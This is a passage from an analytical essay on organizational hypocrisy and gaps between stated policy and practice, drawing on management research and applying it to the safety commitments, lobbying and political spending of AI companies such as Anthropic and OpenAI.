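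Buybacks also provide a rough test of whether policy-practice gaps close when outsiders can see them. Until 2004, American companies didn't have to disclose whether they were buying the shares they had said they would buy. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, then required them to report their purchases every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure* (2007) tracks 365 programs announced in 2004 and finds that companies had become more likely to complete their buybacks than before. This is what we would expect if visibility helps close the gap, although economic conditions also differed between the periods and could account for part of the change. The rule doesn't prevent companies from completing buybacks that are a poor use of shareholders' money.

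### Faking it and muddling through

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied how 17 multinational companies handled their social responsibilities. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including activists, regulators, trade unions and investment funds. They grouped the companies into pairs and trios similar in industry, size and international reach, so that each group contained at least one company that consistently carried out its social policies and one that didn't.

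The companies' written commitments were nearly identical. All 17 mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, published an ethical code and reported on their social and environmental performance, at least partly following a common set of guidelines. Sixteen had joined the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise to follow responsible practices. The one company that hadn't joined was among the best at carrying out its policies.

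The researchers assessed what the companies did by checking whether they had social performance targets, whether these counted in managers' appraisals, and whether social concerns affected strategy and daily operations. They combined the interviews with internal documents and scores from three rating agencies. Seven companies consistently did what their policies said, five did so in part, and five did so very little.

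The researchers then looked for combinations of circumstances shared by companies with the same result, and found two that were associated with decoupling. They considered whether outsiders could see what a company was doing, whether those outsiders agreed about what it should do, whether managers agreed with one another, and whether managers saw social responsibility mainly as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk.

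In the first pattern, which the researchers call evasive decoupling, outsiders had trouble seeing what the company was doing, and managers disagreed about its responsibilities and saw them mainly as a way to reduce risk. Three companies fit this pattern, one each in mining, energy, and food and drink. All three had placed their social responsibility staff in communications or corporate relations departments. An executive at the food company said that it had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its internal behavior. The gap at these companies appears to have been deliberate, though not everyone wanted it. The mining company's head of compliance wanted colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but the management team cared only about the financial results.

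In the second combination, outsiders disagreed about what the company should do, and so did its managers. This could produce a gap even where outsiders could see the company's practices fairly well. The researchers found little sign of deceit in the three companies that fit this pattern, two in high technology and one in chemicals. Headquarters adopted a policy, and local managers interpreted it differently or lacked the skills to apply it. At one of the technology companies, an environmentalist who had visited factories in China found that headquarters staff didn't know enough about conditions there. The researchers call this emergent decoupling, or muddling through. It can happen without outsiders deliberately overlooking the gap, which Meyer and Rowan's account requires.

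Other companies carried out their policies even though they could hide their conduct or the people around them wanted different things. Outsiders found it just as hard to see inside another food company, but its managers had a reason to earn trust that their competitor lacked, because they thought social responsibility would help them recruit good people and work with outside groups. A bank, a technology company and a chemicals company carried out their policies because their managers broadly agreed on what the company owed society, even where outsiders didn't.

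This qualifies Brunsson's view that conflicting demands lead to hypocrisy but doesn't refute it, because the researchers chose the companies so that each group would include both good and bad performers. That is a sensible way to study why similar companies behave differently, but it can't show whether gaps are more common in industries where demands conflict.

The study has other limits. The two patterns have a coverage score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a good deal of the decoupling in these companies fits neither. Managers at one mining company, for instance, agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities, and the company did little. The researchers also say they would need data over time, or experiments, to know whether the circumstances they identified cause decoupling. Their evidence that some companies were faking comes partly from critics' accusations, and critics can mistake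 confusion for deliberate deception.

### When a policy becomes real

A gap can also close from within, when an organization begins to follow a policy it had adopted only symbolically. This is called recoupling, and András Tilcsik (2010) describes a case in *From Ritual to Reality*. A government agency in a post-Communist country came under pressure to distribute its budget by a formal method. Its senior officials adopted the method on paper but kept distributing money at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, they hired people to do the calculations and write the documents. These recruits believed in the method, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to follow it.

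This is one agency, and its officials might have given in anyway. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone at the top becoming sincere. A technology company that sets up a safety team mainly to impress outsiders will probably have to hire people who care about safety, and they may not accept a purely symbolic role. To change anything, they would need some say over what the company does, which the agency's recruits eventually gained.

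Putting a policy into practice can also do harm. Ramoglou and colleagues studied a development charity, which they call TDO, with a head office in Britain and projects in Asia on energy, food, water and poverty. Donors had begun to worry about whether charities spent their money well. In response, head office introduced "beneficiary statistics", which counted the people each project reached.

The Asian office took the measure seriously. It had been good at developing small projects suited to local conditions, but it now repeated existing projects to raise the count. According to outside consultants, the office did this to gain a "few thousand additional beneficiaries" and avoided campaigning for policy changes, whose beneficiaries are much harder to count. Its health work turned into "counting toilets". The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that people became healthier.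 The director for Asia called this a success story "in the books" and a failure for the staff.

In Bromley and Powell's terms, the charity closed a policy-practice gap and opened a means-ends gap. It would have served its mission better if the Asian office had filled in the forms and carried on as before. The agency and the charity both followed their policies, so their results depended on how good those policies were. A company that follows a badly designed safety policy could be less safe than one that ignores it, if the policy takes staff away from more useful work.

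Ramoglou and colleagues argue that people who impose a policy often don't expect anyone to take it seriously, and count on the recipients to understand this without being told. Recipients who don't share that background may carry out a policy that was meant for show. It is difficult to establish whether that happened at the charity, because unspoken expectations leave little trace. The researchers recommend that policymakers explain openly what they expect. But if head office had told its staff that the statistics were only for donors, the donors might have found out, and the statistics would then have been useless for winning their trust. Meyer and Rowan had already warned that an organization undermines itself by admitting that its structure is for show.

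### What documents can't show

Inferring a gap between policy and practice from documents alone can be badly misleading, though researchers are tempted to do it because reading policies and reports takes much less work than observing an organization. In Crilly and colleagues' study, seven companies carried out their policies and five did very little, yet the two groups barely differed in their ethical codes, mission statements and memberships.

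Documents can also make a company look worse than it is. One of the chemicals companies had treated its staff well for many years before it had a written policy on the subject, and an executive said it wrote the policy only "because we were forced to report". Before then, a researcher looking for written commitments would have missed the practice.

Asking outsiders doesn't fully solve the problem. Crilly and colleagues collected 420 ratings of companies' social performance from the outsiders they interviewed, and compared 302 of these with scores from a rating agency that had better information. In banking and food, outsiders consistently rated companies higher than the agency did, and they explained their ratings partly by citing schemes whose members monitor themselves. But agency scores partly reflect how visibly a company writes about its responsibilities, so the researchers checked the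 scores against interviews and internal records.

How long a policy has been in place also matters. One of the banks they studied had the traits of a company that carries out its policies, but its record was mediocre. It had adopted its policy only in 2004, later than the others, and subsequent ratings suggested that it was improving. A researcher who visited only once could easily have concluded that the bank didn't intend to carry out its policy, when it had just started later.

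The same difficulties apply to AI companies. A developer usually writes both its safety framework and the report on its test results. Outsiders can't be sure from the report whether a test with no published result was run, or whether a published test was run well. Better evidence would be similar to what Crilly and colleagues looked for inside companies, such as whether a manager's bonus depends on safety as well as on shipping the product, and whether safety staff have ever delayed a launch. This evidence would still reveal only policy-practice decoupling. Detecting the other kind would require finding out whether the tests predict real danger, which the company itself may not know.

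## The case that AI companies are managing rival constituencies

A frontier AI developer can train its next model and still adopt a policy on when it would stop and publish an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. If Brunsson's theory holds for AI companies, a company that depends on investors, regulators and anxious employees at once will tend to do all three, regardless of who runs it or what its leaders privately believe.

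The similarity between OpenAI and Anthropic is some evidence for this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, and the two companies are now rivals. Yet both warn of disaster, ask governments for rules, sell increasingly powerful models and court stock market investors. If one leader's dishonesty had caused the gap between what OpenAI says and does, the people who left should have been able to avoid the same gap at Anthropic. They did not, which suggests that it comes from what any such company needs from outsiders. However, two companies are a small sample, and they also imitate each other.

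### Why a product company would need hypocrisy

Brunsson's own account seems to rule out this explanation. AI developers make products, and he thought hypocrisy harmed organizations that depend on making products, because their members use talk and decisions to coordinate the work. For example, engineers who treated their company's public calls for a slowdown as instructions would delay the models it wanted them to finish.

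The reply is that AI companies no longer depend only on their products. Brunsson argued in 1986 that companies become more political as they come to depend on the state. A state contains conflicting demands, so a company that wants its support has to reflect those conflicts. He also suggested that companies may invite conflict by treating more issues as their concern, such as their workers' health. AI companies that warn their technology could endanger humanity have taken on a very broad concern.

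AI companies also need public approval because training a model requires huge data centers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 midterm elections. A company that loses public support may find it harder to build its models.

This reply works for talk aimed at outsiders, because engineers don't use an essay written for senators to decide which model to train. It works less well for safety frameworks, which staff also have to follow. If a company worded its framework to please everyone, its testers wouldn't know which tests to run or when to delay a release. Brunsson also expected political organizations to get worse at taking action, yet AI companies release new models every few months. Either they aren't very political so far, or they keep the people who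 train models out of the politics.

A company that needs the state has options other than hypocrisy. Brunsson describes an "iron triangle" in which businesses, politicians and officials support one another against the rest of society, so the businesses don't have to reflect anyone else's demands. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon suggests that Anthropic, at least, isn't part of such a triangle.

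### Public appeals and private lobbying

Swedish municipalities hid their party conflicts when negotiating with companies and displayed them before elections. AI companies would similarly be separating their audiences if they told the public they wanted regulation and then resisted it when a legislature drafted it.

OpenAI's record partly fits. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue those that didn't. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. This is consistent with Altman's testimony, which called for a federal agency. But Congress was not about to create one,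 so in practice OpenAI's position left developers without a binding safety law.

Anthropic's record on the same bill is mixed. In July 2023, Amodei told senators that the law should require tests and audits during training and make models meet certain standards before release. A year later, Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove the parts of the bill that allowed enforcement before any harm had happened, and to focus on companies that cause actual catastrophes. It said best practices in AI safety were still being researched, so the state shouldn't write them into law yet. The legislature granted most of its requests. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it, and he vetoed it. In September 2025, the company endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, which doesn't set any standard that models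 have to pass.

Both companies were meanwhile becoming serious lobbyists. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that they hardly spent any time in Washington a few years ago. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. These sums are still modest for the industry; Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter.

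The totals for later in the year are less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts combined lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% on the second. That implies roughly $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two counts evidently include different things, so they don't form a single series.

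More importantly, the sums don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Companies must disclose the subjects they lobby on, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists "AI safety standards" among Anthropic's, but that subject could cover efforts to strengthen a standard or to weaken it. The nonprofit American Action Forum, which POGO cites, counts at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress and classifies about half as meant to reduce harm. POGO also notes that some companies favor more oversight, so when a company asks for rules and spends more on lobbying, its lobbying may match its public position.

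Election spending is easier to interpret, because candidates take positions. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to Gizmodo, Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave it $12.5 million that year.

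Anthropic has funded the other side. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, citing the risks that people will misuse AI and that AI systems will act against their users' intentions. The group's priorities include controls on chip exports and more transparency from AI companies, and it opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million.

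The two networks opposed each other that June in a Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Stan puts Public First's spending in support of him at about $15 million, while Fortune (2026) reports $19 million from a wider set of pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Awkwardly for Anthropic, its co-founder Jack Clark had warned in 2025 that fines under the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that spent over $100 million on computing power.

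OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. It also says it doesn't direct the Leading the Future network or have insight into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that this account is incomplete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was one of the people who advised on creating the network, and people in AI policy believe he chose one of its two leaders. That belief is hearsay, but neither OpenAI nor the network denied it when asked.

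Anthropic says that Public First Action must use both gifts for public education and policy work, and can't use them to influence elections. But Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) explains that the group is tied to two super PACs that back candidates. A gift for education can free other donors' money for campaigns, though there is no evidence that this happened here. Amodei gave more directly, personally donating $1 million to the Public First network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

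So the case for separate audiences is uneven. In 2026, most of Anthropic's political money supported the kind of rules its leaders ask for in public, which looks more like consistency than hypocrisy. The gap between its words and actions was wider in 2024, when it asked California to remove provisions similar to ones Amodei had recommended to the Senate. OpenAI shows the pattern better in 2026, when Altman called for an international body able to slow AI down while the company's president, Brockman, was a major donor to opponents of state regulation. But if Brockman really acted alone, the gift wasn't OpenAI's, and Brunsson's theory doesn't apply to it. If he didn't, OpenAI has misled people about it, which is a more ordinary fault.

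The public's influence as a constituency is clearer. As people turned against data centers and worried about their jobs, the networks retreated. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, after they had put $50.7 million into the primaries. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Warnings, releases and share sales

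The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that Anthropic confidentially filed to go public on 1 June 2026, about a week after raising $65 billion from private investors. In the week of the filing, Anthropic also published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for an internationally coordinated "slowdown or pause" in frontier development. They disclosed that, by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its own software.

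OpenAI filed its own papers on 8 June, the same day Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published their proposal for an international body. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. On 10 June, Amodei wrote that policy was moving too slowly and that transparency rules alone were no longer enough. This was closer to what he had told the Senate in 2023 than to the bill Anthropic endorsed in 2025. Both companies were also giving away extra usage to attract developers. Neither answered The Next Web's questions about the tension.

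Runtown's politicians separated conflict and action by alternating between them over several years. The warnings and releases in June don't fit that pattern, because they were only a day or two apart. OpenAI's pause in training that August, followed by its launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, is a better example of separation over time. But even this is weak evidence of a cycle, because the pause followed a specific accident and a cycle would have to repeat at least once.

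A subtler way to use time is to put the restraint in the future. Brunsson noticed that people drawing up a budget can discuss many more projects than people reviewing last year's spending, because nobody has had to choose yet. The proposals of June 2026 have the same advantage. The international body that Altman and Pachocki proposed didn't exist, so they could support its power to slow AI down without slowing anything at the time. A company can also change a promise before it comes due, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its scaling policy in 2026.

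Separation by issue fits the June events better. Brunsson's municipalities fought openly over taxes but sought agreement on city planning. International coordination is a convenient subject for an AI company to argue about in public, because the company can't carry out the policy itself and its engineers don't have to change their work. Training and launching a model take thousands of coordinated steps, and companies don't invite the public to debate them. The stock-market filings were another separate issue, with their own lawyers and readers. Because the filings were confidential at first, outsiders couldn't compare what the companies told the authorities about growth with what they told everyone else about slowing down.

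Separation by issue also has limits. If Amodei's account is accurate, safety concerns affected Anthropic's training schedule in November, when the company delayed training by six weeks.

### The people who check and the people who ship

Brunsson's remaining method is to give conflicting jobs to different parts of the organization. At an AI company, one group might study harm and write principles while another builds the product, with little connection between them. Three interview studies suggest that technology companies often work roughly like this.

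For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Other employees generally welcomed the ethics workers and agreed with their aims. But product managers controlled the schedule and the money, and ethics workers tended to be overruled when their advice threatened a launch date. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when fixing it was hardest.

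Companies also rewarded staff for improving metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and harm is hard to quantify. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing its platform down. He never saw anyone produce evidence that solid. Managers also constantly reorganized teams, which broke up the personal relationships ethics workers relied on in place of formal power.

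The clearest sign of separation comes from a director at a large technology company who didn't work on ethics. He told the researchers, "I haven't had the need to consult the fairness team." He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly accused his part of the company of racial bias in its algorithms.

A year later, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, all of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees' work had become more organized, with standard documents, reusable tools and steps built into the release process. But they still had no authority over products, and they got changes made mainly by arguing that the changes were legally required or would improve the product. It was much harder to get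 anyone to act on a harm that was neither illegal nor a defect, which is what "minimum viable ethics" refers to. This resembles means-ends decoupling, since the ethics staff had set up procedures that often didn't change the product.

Product managers report having less authority than the ethics workers' accounts suggest. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs in several countries. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders had set, not as the people who decide whether an ethical concern should stop a product. They could review their own work or protect users' data without asking anyone, but they needed support from above to commission an audit or delay a product.

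Together, these studies show how a company can do little about harm even when people at several levels sincerely care about it. The ethics worker thinks the product manager decides, the product manager waits for the leadership, and the director assumes the launch review would have caught any problem.

This evidence has weaknesses. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice, so the 25 who talked may be unusual. The first two studies mostly concern fairness and similar problems in ordinary products, and some of the managers in the third merely used AI tools at work. Frontier developers have published rules under which a dangerous test result should delay a release, and their safety staff may have more power than a fairness team at an advertising company. Similar interviews at Anthropic or OpenAI would help, especially about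 a launch that safety staff had opposed.

### What lying doesn't explain

Many people at AI companies say they fear what they are building, and they have better information than outsiders and could easily find work elsewhere. This is evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that AI leaders don't believe their warnings and issue them for publicity or to win favorable laws. If the warnings are lies, these employees are either taking part in the deception or badly fooled by it.

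On the constituency reading, an AI company can warn about AI and speed it up without anyone intending that overall result. Someone who fears a catastrophe can join to work on safeguards, while one colleague makes training cheaper and another writes to senators about the danger. Each does an honest job, and each job makes the others more useful to the company. The safeguards let it sell to cautious customers, cheaper training lets it sell more, and the letters help it keep its worried employees.

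Former employees would be well placed to expose invented warnings, but those who resigned in protest in 2026 mainly complained that the companies took the danger too lightly. The timing in June is also odd for a deception, since a careful liar would avoid calling for a pause in the same fortnight as a product launch and a share filing, when any journalist could compare them. Departments that each follow their own calendar would create this overlap without noticing it, or without having the authority to stop it.

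A company managing rival constituencies can still lie. Whether OpenAI kept its distance from Leading the Future is a question of fact, and pointing to its many constituencies doesn't answer it. Pressure from them could even be the motive for a false statement, if the truth would lose the company support it needs.

### Explaining too much, and excusing too little

Like Brunsson's theory, the constituency reading tends to explain too much. Under this reading, Anthropic releases a model to please investors or delays one to please its staff, and it issues a warning for the public or stays silent for customers.

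The claim that AI companies are managing rival constituencies has to predict what they will do, not just explain what they have done. It implies, for example, that a company will restrain itself mainly when some group can punish it for not doing so, and that it will talk less about safety if safety-minded employees lose their bargaining power. The claim would be in doubt if Anthropic kept accepting costly delays after those employees had left and the public had lost interest, or if a company with a single dominant customer and no worried staff showed the same gap between words and deeds.

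Alexander pointed out that some of these leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and so before they had investors, customers or regulators to satisfy. This counts against a strong version of the case, because those constituencies can't have created the leaders' beliefs. At most, constituencies influence which beliefs the leaders express, to whom, and how far the company acts on them.

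Even if this reading is right, it explains the gap without settling whether anyone should have acted differently. Government Executive's *Organizational Hypocrisy* (2006) summarizes Brunsson as arguing that inconsistency is "not necessarily bad" and might be the only way organizations can operate. The article applies his idea to the federal agencies that handled Hurricane Katrina. Knowing that every agency says more than it does may help explain why the response failed, but it would be a poor answer to people who waited for help that didn't come.

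AI companies have less excuse than a government, because they chose many of the groups whose demands now conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI decided to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors who expect growth, and then to seek more from the stock market. Their leaders could see at the time that each step would make the demand for faster progress harder to refuse.

The interview studies also suggest that leaders can narrow the gap if they want to. Smith and colleagues found some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed to them or the company had adopted principles. This is a correlation in self-reported data, so it may overstate the effect. Still, the ethics workers in the earlier studies mostly lacked things executives can give, such as a budget, a place early in the schedule and the authority to delay a launch. The intern Ali and colleagues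 interviewed had three different bosses in three months, so his company was willing to reorganize when it saw a reason to.

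## The case that talk ahead of action can bring action about

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study business communication in Denmark and Sweden, argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a company's statements about its corporate social responsibility (CSR) can help improve its conduct even if it doesn't fully live up to them. They call such statements aspirational talk, meaning descriptions of an organization that its practice doesn't yet match. On the constituency reading, an AI company's warnings satisfy one group while its products satisfy another. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen think accounts of this kind overlook the effects the talk may have later.

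### How a statement can lead to action

*Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people do some things simply by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, even if they later break it. Austin distinguished this act from its effect on listeners, which speakers can't fully control. The paper applies this distinction to companies. A company that announces a recycling policy has already done something, but whether anyone recycles more depends on how employees, customers and campaigners respond.

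They therefore disagree with colleagues who are content to say that talk is action. People who want a company to do something about climate change usually want more than statements.

A public statement can lead to action in several ways. Organizations often don't know how to meet an ideal when they adopt it, and they need to discuss it to find out. Once the statement is public, critics can quote it against the company, employees may want the company to live up to it, and competitors may copy it.

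There is some evidence that talk ahead of action can bring action about. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of banks that adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary rules on the social and environmental risks of the projects banks finance. The study concluded that organizations can talk themselves into "moral entrapment", in which pressure from activists, journalists, regulators and their own staff makes a declared ideal hard to abandon. Lisa Koep, who studied the Irish food industry, found that ambitious claims made companies uneasy and afraid of failing, which she thinks led them to work harder. According to Emerald Publishing, one executive told her that public statements act as a "commitment device". At Oticon, a hearing-aid company, employees partly talked themselves into a new organizational structure while answering journalists' questions about it.

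These studies show that talk can come before action and plausibly contribute to it, but not how often it does. Outside pressure is also part of the mechanism, and that pressure might have changed the same companies even if they had said nothing.

### The quarrel with Brunsson

*Timely hypocrisy* credits Brunsson with showing that conflicting demands make some hypocrisy almost inevitable, but rejects his claim that talk generally compensates for action. One of Brunsson's examples is a council for gender equality, whose creation reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, so action can wait. The paper argues that if talk usually worked this way, talking about responsibility would hinder acting responsibly.

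They also think he looks at too short a period. A council that begins as a substitute for action may later publish figures that embarrass management, or employees may start asking what it is for.

This criticism is a little unfair to Brunsson, who acknowledged that unrealistic goals can inspire staff. The three note that he also discussed unstable hypocrisy, in which talk gradually becomes action, but he thought hypocrisy was mostly stable. So they disagree about how common each pattern is, and neither side offers a count.

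They conclude that critics shouldn't demand perfect consistency. A company that expects to be called a hypocrite whenever it falls short can protect itself by promising only what it already does, which would leave critics less to hold it to. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2017), in *License to Critique*, add that a company preoccupied with following a standard may stop asking whether the standard does any good. For example, it may drop suppliers that use child labor, which can leave the families poorer and the children less likely to go to school.

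### Four modes of hypocrisy over time

*Timely hypocrisy* distinguishes four ways companies handle a gap between their words and conduct over time. Aspiration and deferment concern what a company has yet to do, while evasion and re-narration concern what it has already done. The paper's examples come from industries such as oil, clothing and food, but all four ways apply to AI companies too.

Aspiration means stating an ideal that the company doesn't yet meet. Companies often word the ideal as if they already met it, because that is more inspiring. The oil company BP did this with its slogan "Beyond Petroleum". In AI, an example is Amodei's call in September 2026 for developers to slow down. He made it before Anthropic had disclosed any delay in its own training.

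Aspiration turns into deferment once the company has to explain why it hasn't acted as promised. It keeps the ideal but gives a reason for waiting, or does something related in the meantime. When critics of Nike's equality campaign pointed out that the company paid its own workers unequally, Nike gave million-dollar grants to promote equality in communities and promised to review its pay. Anthropic provided an example of deferment in AI when it told California's legislators in 2024 that it was too early to write best practices in AI safety into law, a year after Amodei had urged senators to require tests.

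Deferment looks bad, but it concedes that the ideal still applies, so critics can ask for a new date.

To tell deferment from evasion, one can ask whether the complaint is about something the company still has to do or something it has already done. A company evades when it avoids discussing its past conduct, plays it down or distances itself from it. The Danish company FLSmidth never told workers at its asbestos mine in Cyprus that the work might cause cancer. When researchers documented this, management replied that it had obeyed the law of the time. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't direct the super PAC network Leading the Future may be an example from AI. According to Transformer, the statement left out that OpenAI's head of global affairs had advised on the network's creation.

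Re-narration retells an awkward episode from a company's past in a more flattering form, whereas evasion leaves it out. When critics attacked Nestlé in 2010 for buying palm oil linked to the destruction of Indonesian forests, the company replied that it shared their concern and had committed to using certified sustainable palm oil by 2015. A very mild example from AI is Anthropic's explanation that missing a testing deadline by three days had made the tests better.

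The three think that any of these modes can lead to improvement if other people keep pressing the company. A company that rewrites its past, for instance, shows that it knows what it should have done. But the modes describe what a company says and can't be used to predict what it will do, because a company that will meet its goal in five years can make the same statement today as one that never will.

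### Fairfax's legal defense of hypocrisy

Lisa Fairfax, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further in *For Corporate Hypocrisy* (2025), arguing that hypocrisy has benefits that truthful corporate speech can't provide. She also thinks people use the word "hypocrisy" for four quite different things.

Historical hypocrisy occurs when a company's statements conflict with its past behavior. ExxonMobil's commitments on climate change are an example, because the company spent decades questioning whether climate change was real. Fairfax thinks such a company should admit its past and say what it will do differently, but she warns that harping on old misdeeds could discourage the companies that most need to change.

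In misaligned hypocrisy, a company doesn't realize what its statement requires, or people disagree about what it requires. Starbucks expressed support for Black Lives Matter while its dress code stopped employees from wearing the movement's slogan, and it may not have seen the conflict. Many accusations against AI companies may be of this type. Amodei and his critics, for example, disagree about whether it is consistent to fear AI and keep building it.

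Siloed hypocrisy occurs when the person making a statement doesn't know what colleagues elsewhere in the company are doing. Fairfax suggests this may explain why Google publicly opposed a law although one of its policy managers had attended a meeting aimed at supporting that law. She doesn't consider ignorance a full excuse, because directors have a legal duty to set up systems that keep them informed, and a company could keep its departments apart on purpose.

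Only pure hypocrisy is close to lying, because the speaker knows that the statement conflicts with what the company does and that the company has no plan to change. It is the kind most likely to lead investors to sue for fraud, but they must also show that the statement was material (important enough to matter to them). Courts often dismiss vague claims about social values as "puffery", exaggeration that nobody should rely on. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer vague ideals to measurable ones, and vague ideals are the hardest for critics to use against them.

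Fairfax claims that hypocrisy has several benefits. A company that pretends to hold a value shows that it thinks the public holds that value. Once someone exposes the pretense, people can make better decisions about the company, and the company may start telling the truth. AT&T, for example, spoke up for voting rights while giving money to politicians who sponsored restrictive voting laws. Under pressure, it admitted that it sometimes supports officials whose positions it doesn't fully share. Exposure can also change conduct. Starbucks reversed its clothing rule, and the drug company AbbVie left several advocacy groups that had backed restrictions on voting.

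Her best argument is that even a false claim gives people leverage over a company. When a company falsely claims to care about racism, its employees and customers can demand proof, but if it truthfully says it doesn't care, nobody can use its words to make it behave better.

She therefore objects to "hushing", in which companies fall silent to avoid accusations of hypocrisy. She cites a 2022 report in which a quarter of 1,200 companies that had spoken publicly about climate said they would stop publicizing their emissions targets. In her view, the realistic alternative to hypocrisy is usually silence, which gives the public no information and critics nothing to use. Her figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that stops publicizing a target may still be working toward it.

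Most of the benefits Fairfax describes also come from exposing hypocrisy. She acknowledges that until then, a company can enjoy a reputation it hasn't earned and may head off regulation. So her argument supports tolerating ambitious statements only where outsiders have a decent chance of checking them. Part of her evidence that companies change comes from *Timely hypocrisy*, so the two works don't independently support the same conclusion.

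### Critch's reformative hypocrisy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied a similar idea to AI companies in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It* (2024). People often call these companies hypocrites for admitting that AI could cause human extinction. Critch thinks some of these attacks are harmful because they punish companies for an honest admission that could help bring about regulation.

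Critch imagines several companies that all say nobody should be allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, without regulation. One company refrains from building it, which is honest and consistent. Another builds it, openly admits that this conflicts with the rule it wants, and uses its money and position to campaign for that rule. Critch calls this reformative hypocrisy and thinks it can do more good than abstaining, because it diverts resources from a dangerous activity into stopping that activity.

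A company that makes the same admission but dismisses regulation as hopeless commits what he calls erosive hypocrisy, which is honest but weakens the norm. Dishonest hypocrisy is worse still, because the company either builds AGI in secret while condemning it, or builds it openly and calls for regulation while covertly undermining it.

So Critch thinks a company must both admit that its conduct conflicts with the norm it urges and actively support reform. He concedes that sabotage can pass for reform for a long time, so critics have to watch what a company does with its influence.

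Critch compares reformative hypocrisy to the feedback that keeps a body stable, in which a harmful change triggers a response that reduces it. Sweating keeps a person's temperature steady only if it removes heat as fast as the body produces it. For his argument to hold, a company's campaign for regulation must likewise reduce the danger by more than its products increase it, but Critch doesn't explain how to measure either effect.

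Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action are the kind of support he has in mind. Together they came to about 0.25 percent of the revenue Mowshowitz reports for the company's third quarter. Money is a crude measure of support, because a chief executive's testimony costs almost nothing and might matter more. But the comparison suggests that a company can sincerely support reform and still do far more to speed up AI than to restrain it.

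### The aspiration that never comes due

The main objection to this argument is that a company can call any gap an aspiration and keep it open forever. Christensen and his co-authors take this risk seriously in *Timely hypocrisy*. They quote a warning about always "becoming" but never "arriving", and give the example of chocolate makers such as Hershey, Mars and Nestlé. These companies all expressed support for ending child slavery, but studies and documentaries show that producers in West Africa still rely on child labor for cheap cocoa.

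Repeating a promise can also weaken its effect. Christensen and colleagues call this "aspirational inflation", in which people who hear too many ambitious claims get bored and stop expecting any of them to matter. Winkler, Etter and Castelló argue in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) that employees may at first pay close attention to an ideal, but disengage if managers keep repeating it while practice contradicts it. They think managers need to let employees contest the ideal and restate it in terms of their own work.

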